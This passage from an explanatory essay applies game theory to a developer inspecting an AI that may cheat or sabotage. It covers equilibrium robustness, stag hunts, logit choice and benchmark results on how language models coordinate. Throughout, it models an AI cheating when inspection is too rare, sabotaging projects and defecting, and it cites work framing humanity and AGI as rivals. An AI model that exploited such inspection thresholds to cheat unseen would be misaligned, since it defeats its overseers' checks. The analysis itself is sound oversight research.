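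Cancelling was already an equilibrium before the change, because a developer that expected sabotage would cancel, and the AI would then have nothing to gain from either action. In general, the set of equilibria is upper hemicontinuous in the payoffs, so after a small enough change, every equilibrium of the new game is close to some equilibrium of the old one. But the set is not lower hemicontinuous, so an old equilibrium may have no new one near it.

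The difference comes from ties between strategies. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy must be at least as good as every alternative. If this holds in a series of games whose payoffs approach those of a final game, it also holds in the final game, so new equilibria can't suddenly appear far from the old ones. But where a strategy is exactly as good as an alternative, even the smallest change in payoffs can make it worse, and the equilibrium that relied on it may disappear.

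In 1962, Wu Wen-tsün and Jiang Jia-he described equilibria without this weakness. They called an equilibrium essential if every game with sufficiently similar payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. Honest work is not part of an essential equilibrium when the AI gets 2 from both honest work and sabotage. It was part of one in the original version of the project, where sabotage gave the AI only 1, because small payoff changes could not make sabotage as good for the AI as honest work.

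In 1973 Harsanyi introduced a stronger condition. Roughly, an equilibrium is regular if the equations that define it have a unique solution nearby and that solution moves smoothly as the payoffs change. Every regular equilibrium is also essential. The mixed equilibrium of the inspection game is regular. With a gain g and a loss l from getting caught, the inspection rate is g/(g + l), which rises by about 0.016 when g goes from 1 to 1.1. Harsanyi showed that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of producing a game with an irregular equilibrium.

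This gives a developer only limited reassurance. Real payoffs don't come from a random draw, and some designs create ties on purpose, for example by rewarding an AI equally for two outcomes so that it has no reason to interfere with the choice between them. A near-tie is as dangerous as an exact tie if the estimation error is larger than the gap. Regularity concerns only whether the equilibrium survives, so a payoff error can still cause a large loss. In the inspection game, the developer loses 82 even though the equilibrium is regular.

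### How often do equilibria survive noise?

*Noisy Games* (Varsos, Flouris and Bitsaki, 2023) studies payoff errors that can be large. In its model, each of two players receives its own copy of a game, with a normally distributed random error in every payoff. Neither player suspects that its copy is wrong, so each finds an equilibrium of its own copy and plays its part of it. The players then receive the true payoffs for the strategies they chose.

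They ran 3,000 repetitions at each noise level for four games in which each player has two actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best to defect whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Their "Win-Win" game also has a single equilibrium in pure strategies, but that equilibrium is the best joint outcome. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, both players randomize equally between their actions in equilibrium. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but disagree about which action to coordinate on. This game has two pure equilibria and one mixed one.

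An equilibrium survived if the noisy versions still had one that used the same actions with nearly the same probabilities, to within 0.01 or 0.001. With very little noise, the equilibria of all four games almost always survived. As the noise grew, the share of repetitions in which every original equilibrium survived fell at different speeds:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Win-Win, it fell to about 25%.
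- In Matching Pennies, it fell much faster and ended near zero.
- In the Battle of the Sexes, where three equilibria had to survive at once, it fell faster still and also ended near zero.

Chance alone would produce the 25%. When the noise is much larger than the original payoffs, each player's copy is effectively a random game, and the original action is part of an equilibrium in half of such games, so both players keep their original actions in a quarter of cases. Varsos and colleagues also calculated the effect of noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the Battle of the Sexes, where coordinating is worth 3 to one player and 2 to the other. Even with a looser tolerance of 0.1, the probability that all three equilibria survive is only 3.5%.

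In a two-player game with two actions per player and no ties, the kind of equilibrium depends only on the signs of four payoff differences, two for each player. A pure equilibrium stays the same until an error changes one of these signs. The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium also depend on the sizes of the differences, so any error shifts them.

In the inspection game, the AI's payoff is 4 higher from complying than from cheating when it is inspected, and 1 higher from cheating than from complying when it is not. The gain from undetected cheating would have to fall by more than 1 before the mixed equilibrium was replaced by a different kind of equilibrium, but an error a tenth of that size lowers the developer's payoff by 82.

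Whether an equilibrium survives a payoff error is therefore a poor guide to the losses that error causes. If the AI's true gain were 1.05, the equilibrium inspection rate would be 0.208. The developer's rate of 0.2 would count as close enough by the 0.01 standard, even though the AI would respond by cheating every time. Players can also do better when the equilibrium does not survive. Varsos and colleagues found that noise made the best joint outcome more common in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium is bad for both players, and less common in Win-Win and the Battle of the Sexes.

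These percentages don't carry over directly to a developer and an AI, because both players in the paper are mistaken about the whole game, including their own payoffs. More often, only the developer would be mistaken, and the AI would act on its true payoffs. That is worse for the developer, because the AI's response then follows its real interests instead of being partly random.

### When payoffs vary from task to task

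Random variation in the AI's payoffs is less harmful if the developer knows how much they vary. Harsanyi proved in 1973 that mixed equilibria can arise without anyone randomizing. In his model, each player's payoffs vary slightly in a way that only that player can observe, and each player takes its best action. As the variation shrinks, how often the players choose each action approaches the probabilities of the mixed equilibrium.

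Varying only the AI's gain from undetected cheating is enough here. The gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on the task. The AI knows the gain for each task, while the developer knows only the range. In equilibrium without commitment, the developer inspects at a rate of about 0.215. At that rate, cheating is worthwhile only when the gain is above about 1.098, which is true of one task in ninety. The AI never randomizes, but the developer observes the same rate of cheating as before.

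The variation also makes the developer's loss rise steeply with the error instead of jumping all at once. If the true range is 0.91 to 1.11, the AI cheats on about 6% of tasks and the developer's payoff falls from −1.11 to about −5.1. If the range is 1.0 to 1.2, the AI cheats on about 51% of tasks and the payoff falls to about −41.4. A more precise estimate now helps, because a smaller error causes a smaller loss. The developer's payoff is still very sensitive to an error in the average gain, and more so when the range is narrower.

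### Nearly identical interests

A small payoff error can cause a large loss even if an AI's interests are very close to the developer's. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example with two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two choices. People, who are not players in this game, care only about the quality of the service. Each agent also values that quality, but it gets a bonus of 4 if its own choice is lower, or 2 if the choices are equal.

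If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that lowers its choice to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. Whenever both agents choose the same number above 0, either one can gain 1 in this way by lowering its choice by 1. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each agent gets 2 and people get the worst possible service.

A bonus much smaller than 4 can cause the same fall in quality if the agents can choose quality in finer steps. An agent gains by undercutting by one step whenever half the bonus is more than the step. If quality moves in steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.04 is enough. Each agent's payoff is then never more than 0.04 away from the quality of the service, and quality still falls from 7 to 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that shrinking the step and the bonus together can bring the agents' interests arbitrarily close to those of people.

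With whole-number qualities, the equilibria change abruptly when the bonus passes 2. At a bonus of 1.9, any pair of equal choices is an equilibrium, including both agents choosing 7, so predicting which pair they will choose is a separate problem. At 2.1, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. A designer that estimated the bonus at 1.9 when it was really 2.1 could therefore expect service of quality 7, the highest level, and get quality 0.

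The bound on regret holds in this game too. When both agents choose 7, neither can gain more than 1 by deviating, even with a bonus of 4. But each deviation gives the other agent a reason to deviate further, and these small steps add up to the whole range of quality. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms that optimize only an agent's own payoff would converge to 0. They infer this from the game's structure and do not report testing it.

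Repeating a game can make cooperation stable, but it introduces another threshold. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The game repeats indefinitely, and each player values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. A developer could cooperate until the AI defects once and then defect forever. Against this strategy, cooperating is at least as good for the AI as defecting if

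3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ), or γ ≥ 1/3.

An AI with γ = 0.34 cooperates in every round, but one with γ = 0.33 defects immediately. The developer then gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 per round.

The change can be even more abrupt with many players. Conitzer and Oesterheld report a 2015 study by Catherine Moon and Conitzer of players on a social network, where news of a defection spreads and others may punish it. As the parameters changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly went from all the players to none.

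## Which equilibrium should be expected when there are several?

A developer that knows the AI's payoffs exactly may not know what the AI will do, because many games have more than one equilibrium. Each is stable as long as both sides expect it, but the payoffs alone don't determine which one they will expect. For example, *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports 128 mixed equilibria in one game for evaluating language models. If the developer plays its part in one equilibrium while the AI plays its part in another, the developer can get less than its maximin strategy would have guaranteed.

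### A stag hunt

The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing. Either can catch a hare without help. In the version below, the developer and the AI each choose between an ambitious project, which fails unless both cooperate, and a safe action, whose payoff doesn't depend on the other's choice.

| | AI cooperates | AI plays safe |
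|---|---|---|
| Developer cooperates | Developer 4, AI 4 | Developer 0, AI s |
| Developer plays safe | Developer 2, AI 0 | Developer 2, AI s |

When s is between 0 and 4, the game has two pure equilibria, one in which both sides cooperate and one in which both play safe. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the developer cooperates with probability s/4 and the AI with probability 1/2. The mixed equilibrium is a poor prediction because if either side cooperates slightly more often, the other does best to cooperate every time.

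A developer that cooperates gets 4 if the AI also cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, so cooperating beats the safe payoff of 2 only if the AI cooperates with a probability above 1/2. Cooperating is worthwhile for the AI if it expects the developer to cooperate with a probability above s/4, which is 0.475 when s is 1.9 and 0.525 when s is 2.1.

Both pure equilibria remain equilibria if the error in s is small. If s is 2, for example, the AI loses 2 by deviating from either one, so both hold for any error smaller than 2. But the error can change which of them the developer should expect.

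### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to compare equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for every player. Joint cooperation is payoff-dominant here for any s below 4.

Risk dominance accounts for what each player would lose if it is wrong about the other. In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. The product is (4 − 2) × (4 − s) for joint cooperation and 2 × s for joint safety, and the two are equal when s is 2.

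| | s = 1.9 | s = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product for joint cooperation | 2 × 2.1 = 4.2 | 2 × 1.9 = 3.8 |
| Product for joint safety | 2 × 1.9 = 3.8 | 2 × 2.1 = 4.2 |
| Risk-dominant equilibrium | Both cooperate | Both play safe |

A developer that estimates s at 1.9 when it is really 2.1 would therefore make the opposite prediction. It would cooperate, hoping to get 4. If the AI did what risk dominance predicts from its true payoffs, the developer would get 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by playing safe.

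Risk dominance can also be described using an action's basin of attraction, the range of beliefs about the other player for which that action is best. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), an experiment with human subjects, calls hunting the stag risk-dominant when its basin covers more than half of all possible beliefs. In the game above, the developer's basin for cooperating is exactly half. The AI's is 52.5% when s is 1.9 and 47.5% when s is 2.1, so mutual cooperation is risk-dominant at the lower value but not at the higher one.

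Payoff dominance is much less sensitive to the estimate because it leaves out risk. Its prediction doesn't change until s reaches 4. When s is 3.9, it still predicts that the AI will give up a certain 3.9 for the chance of gaining another 0.1.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two criteria disagree, because they thought rational players would recognise the equilibrium they all prefer. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and relied on risk dominance instead. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that letting the players agree beforehand to cooperate may not help to justify payoff dominance, because the agreement may be worthless. In his example, playing safe gives a payoff of 8 if the other player cooperates and 7 if not, so even a player that intends to play safe would promise to cooperate. In the table above, an AI that plays safe gets s whatever the other player does, so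 it gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth about its plans.

Learning models tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites 1993 work by Michihiro Kandori and colleagues in which persistent small shocks lead a population to that equilibrium in the long run. It also cites behavioural research in which the outcome depends on where the players started. Careful reasoning does not always select the risk-dominant equilibrium either. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* models players who weigh the costs and benefits of further reasoning, and this can justify hunting the stag even for some basins below one half.

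People in larger groups often end up at the cautious equilibrium. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) describes a game in which ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each gets twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. If everyone chooses 10, each gets 10, but if one player chooses 0, those who chose 10 get −10. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, human players settled on an average effort of about 3 to 4 within five to ten rounds.

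### When each side observes the payoffs imperfectly

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a different argument for risk dominance in 1993. In their models, called global games, each player receives its own slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs. This small uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium, the risk-dominant one.

In the stag hunt, suppose the developer and the AI each observe s with a small error, equally likely to be too high or too low. Before observing it, both consider all values of s in the relevant range equally likely. Suppose also that s could be above 4, where the AI would play safe whatever it expected the developer to do, or below 0, where it would cooperate regardless.

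A developer that observes a value above 4 for the safe action plays safe, because cooperating is worth at most 4. An AI that observes exactly 4 thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer has observed a higher value and will play safe. Cooperating is therefore worth at most 2 to the AI, so it plays safe as well. The same argument rules out cooperation at successively lower values down to 2, where a 50% chance of getting 4 is worth as much as the safe action. A similar argument starts from values below 0 and extends cooperation up to 2. In the only remaining equilibrium, each side cooperates if it observes a value below 2 and plays safe if it observes a value above 2.

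Risk dominance gives the same cutoff, and it stays at 2 however small the errors become. The method is called iterated deletion of dominated strategies. *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (2025) describes the central result of the analysis of global games as showing that a threshold strategy survives this deletion.

A single equilibrium makes a model easier to test against data. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) applies the method to coups, where citizens decide at the same time whether to join an attempt to overthrow a government. The model can have several equilibria when there is no uncertainty about the regime's strength, but adding that uncertainty gives one prediction for each set of parameters, which researchers can compare with what happened.

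But the uniqueness depends on assumptions about information that a developer would have to justify. Extreme values of s must be possible, even if they are unlikely, because the argument starts there. Each side also has to understand how the other's errors arise. If both see a sufficiently precise public estimate of s, the argument can fail and there can again be several equilibria. Even when the assumptions hold, the two sides can fail to coordinate near the cutoff. If the developer observes 1.9 and the AI observes 2.1, the developer cooperates alone and gets 0.

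### The e-mail game

Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that a lack of common knowledge can prevent cooperation even when both sides know the payoffs. A fact is common knowledge if both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. His example, the e-mail game, can be adapted to the stag hunt.

Let s be 2.1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Only the AI knows which. If s is 2.1, its computer automatically sends the developer a message. The developer's computer confirms receipt, the AI's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each side can see how many messages its own computer has sent.

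The argument again proceeds step by step:

- If s is 5, the AI plays safe, since even joint cooperation would give it only 4.
- A developer that receives no message thinks s is 5 with a probability of about 92%, because the only other explanation is a lost message. It plays safe.
- An AI that has sent one message but received no confirmation doesn't know whether its message or the confirmation got lost. The probability that its own message got lost is 1/(2 − 0.01), or slightly more than one half. In that case the developer plays safe, so cooperating is worth at most 1.99 to the AI. It plays safe for 2.1.
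- A developer that has received one message but no reply to its confirmation faces the same uncertainty about which message got lost. The chance that the AI cooperates is below one half, so the developer plays safe.

The argument repeats for every later message. When s is 2.1, an average of 99 messages arrive, so both sides know the payoffs, know that the other knows them, and usually have many further levels of such knowledge, yet they still play safe. If s were 1.9, the AI could cooperate after its first message, because its expected payoff from cooperating, 1.99, would exceed the safe payoff. There would then be an equilibrium in which the AI always cooperates when s is 1.9 and the developer cooperates after receiving at least one message.

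The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 matters here too, however many confirmations the players exchange. Rubinstein regarded his result as a paradox, because it seems hard to believe that two players would still refuse to cooperate after a long exchange of confirmations. One can take this as grounds to doubt that real players reason through every step.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris examine such doubts more generally in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (1997). They consider situations where the payoffs are very likely to be those in the table but might be completely different. An equilibrium is robust if every such situation has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. Each player's part in an equilibrium is a best response if the player thinks the other is likely enough to play its part. Kajii and Morris prove that the equilibrium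 is robust if the minimum probabilities the two players need add up to less than 1.

In the stag hunt, the developer cooperates only if it believes the AI will cooperate with probability at least 1/2. The AI's corresponding threshold is s/4. The two thresholds sum to 0.975 when s is 1.9, so joint cooperation is the robust equilibrium. They sum to 1.025 when s is 2.1, so joint safety is the robust equilibrium. Risk dominance is therefore more than a plausible rule of thumb in games of this size, but larger games may have no robust equilibrium.

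Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz reached a more discouraging conclusion in 2007. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other player, whose actions must also be best responses to some belief, and so on. When s is between 0 and 4, both actions in the stag hunt are rationalizable for both sides. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that if the setting is rich enough that every action is dominant for some possible payoffs, an arbitrarily small change in a player's beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one.

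A first-order belief is about the payoffs, a second-order belief is about the other side's first-order belief, and so on. A change in beliefs counts as small if the old and new beliefs nearly agree up to some high order, even if they differ completely beyond it.

For example, suppose the AI and the developer are both certain that s is 2.1, and certain that the other is certain, and so on for twenty levels. At the next level, the chain of beliefs ends with an imagined developer that is certain that s is −1. That developer expects the AI to cooperate, so it cooperates. An AI that expects this also cooperates, because 4 is more than 2.1, and the same reasoning applies at each level back to the real AI, which therefore cooperates too. If the chain instead ended with a developer certain that s is 5, the same steps would lead the real AI to play safe. Measuring the payoffs, or the beliefs in the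 first twenty levels, would not distinguish the two cases.

One could object that such beliefs are contrived, because the example requires a bizarre mistake that nobody makes but that somebody thinks somebody else might think a third party makes, and so on. Kajii and Morris avoid this objection by assuming that both sides start from the same probabilities and asking how often behaviour would change overall. Under that assumption, very strange beliefs can exist but can't be common enough to overturn a robust equilibrium.

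Few people seem to reason this far anyway. In one game used to measure depth of reasoning, players guess a number up to 100 and try to match two thirds of the average guess. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0. Human players typically guess about 37 in the first round, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). That is close to 33, which a player would guess after one step of reasoning, by expecting an average of 50 and taking two thirds of it.

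Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem limits what someone who has checked only finitely many levels of beliefs can conclude, whether or not the strange beliefs are likely. A developer that wants a firmer prediction has to justify an assumption about the remaining levels, for instance that the AI stops reasoning after a few steps.

If the AI does stop early, its starting expectation about the developer matters more than any twentieth-order belief. An AI that thinks the developer is equally likely to cooperate or play safe will cooperate when s is below 2, which again matches risk dominance. If it thinks cooperation is 70% likely, the cutoff rises to 2.8. An error about that expectation then matters more than an error of 0.2 in estimating s.

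### Ties and the power to commit

Commitment can remove the selection problem in the stag hunt, because the developer no longer has to predict which equilibrium the AI expects. If the developer visibly commits to cooperating before the AI chooses, the AI gets 4 from cooperating and s from not cooperating. It therefore cooperates whenever s is below 4, including at 1.9 and 2.1, as long as it believes the commitment.

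Some writers have applied the stag hunt, also called the assurance game, to humanity and a future artificial general intelligence (AGI). *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Totschnig, 2023) describes a situation in which each side is vulnerable to the other. According to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026), Totschnig later modelled this situation as an assurance game and argued that humanity should surrender first if AGI is sufficiently likely to have cooperative motives. Mossakowski and Grass object that a single-turn game whose only moves are attack and surrender leaves out ways for humans to show that they are willing to cooperate.

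Even with commitment, a smaller selection problem remains when the AI is indifferent between two replies. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium breaks such ties in the developer's favour. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the AI picks the reply the developer likes least, so in the inspection game it would cheat at a rate of 0.2.

The weak version may not exist. If the AI cheats when the inspection rate is 0.2, the developer wants to inspect slightly more often, but no rate above 0.2 is the best commitment, because a rate closer to 0.2 would still deter the AI with fewer inspections. Von Stengel and Zamir use this kind of argument to justify the favourable reply in most games. If the developer can get a payoff arbitrarily close to −0.2 by inspecting slightly more often than 0.2, it would not accept less in equilibrium, so an equilibrium exists only if the AI complies at 0.2.

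Their argument works if the favourable reply is the AI's only best response to some commitment. The developer can then shift its strategy slightly towards that commitment and break the tie itself. In the inspection game, a rate of 0.21 is enough if the payoff estimates are right, but not if the AI's true gain from undetected cheating is 1.1.

Sometimes no such commitment exists. In the earlier project example, an AI that gets 2 from either honest work or sabotage is indifferent between them, however likely the developer is to go ahead. The developer goes ahead and gets 10 under strong tie-breaking, but cancels and gets 0 under weak tie-breaking. Adjusting the commitment can't break the tie, but a small extra reward for honest work can, because it changes the AI's payoffs.

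A similar problem arises in the inspection game if the AI loses nothing when caught. Cheating then has an expected payoff of 1 − p, so it is better than complying at every inspection rate below 1 and equally good at 1. Even a developer that inspects everything gets −1 or −11 depending on how the AI breaks the tie. If the AI loses just 0.01 when caught, the threshold falls to about 0.990, and inspecting at 0.995 makes compliance strictly better. A developer that relies on a penalty this small needs to be sure that it isn't zero.

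### How language models choose

Experiments show how language models choose in particular coordination games, but few of these experiments separate payoff dominance from risk dominance. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models play repeated games with two actions per player against each other, simple strategies and people. The 2023 preprint used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but less well in games that require coordination, such as the repeated Battle of the Sexes, where a pair could share the gains by taking turns.

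Akata and colleagues improved GPT-4's coordination by giving it more information about the other player or having it reason about that player before choosing. This suggests that part of the difficulty was predicting the other player rather than reading the payoffs. The models tested are several generations old, so their scores are little evidence of how current systems would perform.

Affonso tested 25 newer models on 38 games and found that coordination rates varied only from 0.62 to 0.85. He concludes that models converge on coordination, while their cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the coordination category combines two stag hunts, two versions of the Battle of the Sexes, a focal-point game, and Matching Pennies, in which the players don't share an interest in matching. An average over such different games can hide large differences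 between models in the stag hunts.

Stag hunts alone show much less agreement. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios based on AI risks, including 317 stag hunts. A language model wrote the scenarios, and a separate run of the same model filtered them. The score is the share of actions that maximize the players' total payoff, which in a stag hunt means cooperating. Selected results follow.

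| Model | Share of cooperative choices in stag hunts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.85 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.57 |

If these rates carried over to the stag hunt above, cooperating would be worth 3.4 to the developer with Gemini 3 Flash and 1.24 with GPT-5.2, compared with 2 from playing safe. The developer would do better to cooperate with Gemini 3 Flash but play safe with Gemini 3 Pro, even though the same company makes both. The better strategy would also change between successive versions, from cooperating with GPT-5.1 to playing safe with GPT-5.2, because the rate fell from 0.55 to 0.31.

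The benchmark doesn't show which selection rule the models follow. Cobben and colleagues checked that nearly all scenarios rank the outcomes as the intended game requires, but a ranking doesn't determine risk dominance. In the stag hunt above, the ranking is the same at 1.9 and 2.1. Payoff differences between scenarios can't explain the spread between models, though, because every model faced the same scenarios. The models must have differed in how they interpreted the stories, what they expected of the other player, or how they weighed the risk.

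In one simulation with known payoffs, neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicted play well. *NetworkGames* (2025) gave language-model agents different personalities and had them play a stag hunt in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. A player who plays safe gets 3 against a cooperator and 1 against another safe player. Cooperating is therefore the better choice whenever the other player is more than 1/3 likely to cooperate, which makes mutual cooperation both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The agents cooperated only 52.7% of the time. Agents with a "feeling" personality cooperated more than those with a "thinking" personality, so the wording of the prompt influenced the choice even though the payoffs stayed the same.

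When all equilibria have the same payoffs, neither criterion can select one. People then often rely on focal points, which are options that stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. For example, two people trying to name the same number between 1 and 100 may both choose 1, 50 or 100.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 such questions, which earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The paper based its measure of coordination on the chance that two randomly chosen players would give the same answer. When told to coordinate, the models in the main analysis were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

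More reasoning did not improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often produced a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their coordination to or above the human level on both sets. The models may therefore have had information about which options stand out to people but used it only when prompted to.

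Aharon and colleagues also studied a game with partly opposed interests, in which two players must agree on who receives each of several disks. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both receive a penalty. The researchers paired recorded human choices with those of two models. With the standard prompt, GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B both earned an average of 28.5, but their human counterparts earned 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. A test that measured only the models' payoffs would have missed this difference of more than 13 points in the human payoffs.

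## What happens if the AI does not choose its best response?

Even if the developer has estimated the AI's payoffs correctly and the AI knows the inspection rate, the AI may still take the action that is worse for it. The calculations so far have assumed that it never does, however small the difference in payoff.

### A model of imperfect choice

A logit response is a choice rule in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to experiments in which psychologists asked people to compare the intensity of two lights or two sounds. People's answers tended to follow the difference in intensity but became partly random when the difference was small. In a game, expected payoffs replace the intensities. A player with two actions, worth π₁ and π₂, takes the first with probability

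1/(1 + exp(−λ(π₁ − π₂))).

The positive number λ is the player's precision. With λ close to 0 the player chooses almost at random, and as λ grows the rule approaches a best response. The more a mistake lowers the player's payoff, the less often the player makes it. If both actions are worth the same, the player takes each half the time.

In the inspection game, cheating is worth 1 − 5p to the AI and complying is worth 0, so the AI cheats with probability

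1/(1 + exp(λ(5p − 1))).

At the recommended rate of p = 0.2, the exponent is zero whatever the AI's precision λ, so the AI cheats half the time. The developer's expected payoff is the average of −0.2 and −82.2, which is −41.2. The developer has estimated the payoffs correctly, but the exact equilibrium fails because it relies on a tie-breaking rule that an imperfect chooser doesn't follow.

A higher inspection rate helps, but how much it helps depends on λ.

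| λ | AI cheats at a rate of 0.25 | Developer's payoff at 0.25 | Developer's best rate | Payoff at best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | −34.2 | 1 | −1.18 |
| 3 | 32% | −25.1 | 0.64 | −0.70 |
| 10 | 8% | −6.1 | 0.36 | −0.38 |
| 100 | Almost never | −0.25 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

*Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) reports that behavioural studies have put people's λ between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The AI's payoffs in the inspection game run from −4 to +1, a range five times as wide, so the equivalent λ is between 0.8 and 3.2. An AI as precise as the people in those studies would cheat between 31% and 45% of the time at an inspection rate of 0.25. The developer's best inspection rate would be at least 0.62.

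*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves a bound on how much a logit chooser loses by its own mistakes and concludes that, for reasonable values of λ, it does nearly as well as a perfect chooser. With λ = 10 and an inspection rate of 0.25, the AI's mistakes lower its own expected payoff by about 0.02 and the developer's by almost 6. An AI that tried to improve its own results would therefore have little reason to correct the mistakes that hurt the developer most.

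### When both sides make mistakes

If both sides choose imperfectly, each has to allow for the other's errors. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, define a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player responds imperfectly to the other's actual choice probabilities, including the other's mistakes. They prove that such an equilibrium exists and that, under the logit rule, it approaches one or more Nash equilibria as the errors shrink. In almost all games, this process also selects a single Nash equilibrium, which is another possible answer to which equilibrium to expect.

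If both players in the inspection game have λ = 1, then in the quantal response equilibrium the developer inspects about 88% of the time and the AI cheats about 3.3% of the time, compared with 20% and 1.1% in the Nash equilibrium. At that rate of cheating, the developer's expected payoff is about 2 higher from inspecting than from not inspecting, and a player with λ = 1 chooses the better of two actions about 88% of the time when their payoffs differ by 2. But giving both players the same λ is arbitrary, because their payoff scales aren't comparable.

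The AI's own payoffs now affect how often it cheats, unlike in the mixed Nash equilibrium. If the developer increases the penalty for getting caught and keeps its inspection rate fixed, an AI that follows a logit choice rule cheats less.

### Careless or indifferent?

A developer can't fully separate an AI's payoffs from its precision by observing its choices, because the logit formula depends only on λ multiplied by the difference in payoffs. An AI with payoffs of +1 and −4 and λ = 10 behaves exactly like one with payoffs of +10 and −40 and λ = 1. This is partly a matter of units, since the scale of payoffs is arbitrary. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, users typically value an outcome at about half a US cent, so the human range of 4 to 16 for λ becomes 800 to 3,200.

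The problem goes beyond units if the developer has seen the AI at only one inspection rate. Two AIs might both gain 1 from undetected cheating, but one loses 4 when caught and has λ = 10, while the other loses 13 and has λ = 1.

| Inspection rate | First AI cheats | Second AI cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 92% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | Almost never | 0.25% |

At a rate of 0.25, a careless AI with a strong dislike of getting caught is indistinguishable from a careful one with a weaker dislike. A developer that lowered the rate to 0.15 would find out which it had, though doing so would have some downside.

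Observing the AI at several inspection rates helps the developer estimate its payoffs and λ. Under the logit rule, the log-odds of cheating fall linearly as the inspection rate rises. The threshold the developer needs is the inspection rate at which the AI cheats half the time, which is 0.2 for the first AI and 1/14 (about 0.07) for the second. In principle, two rates are enough to find both the loss and λ, with the gain as the unit. In practice, the AI must cheat often enough at both rates for the developer to estimate the odds, and λ must be the same at both.

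This method also assumes that the AI's errors follow the logit rule, and much depends on this assumption. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) models a player who sees each action's payoff with a random error that is zero on average. It shows that if the errors for different actions can have different distributions, or can depend on one another, a quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game. A good fit in a single game is then no evidence that the model is correct.

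Goeree and his co-authors give an example of how this happens, which can be adapted to the inspection game. At an inspection rate of 0.3, cheating is worth −0.5 to the AI. Suppose the AI overestimates the value of cheating by 1 nine times in ten and underestimates it by 9 the rest of the time. Its errors average zero, yet it cheats 90% of the time. They reply that applied work normally assumes errors that are independent and have the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, the model makes predictions that data could contradict, such as that a player takes the better of two actions at least half the time.

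That assumption needs its own justification for an AI system. A model that consistently underestimated its chance of getting caught, say because it had encountered few inspections in training, would err toward cheating. A developer who used the logit rule to interpret this frequent cheating would overestimate how much the AI gained from it.

### Planning for people who choose imperfectly

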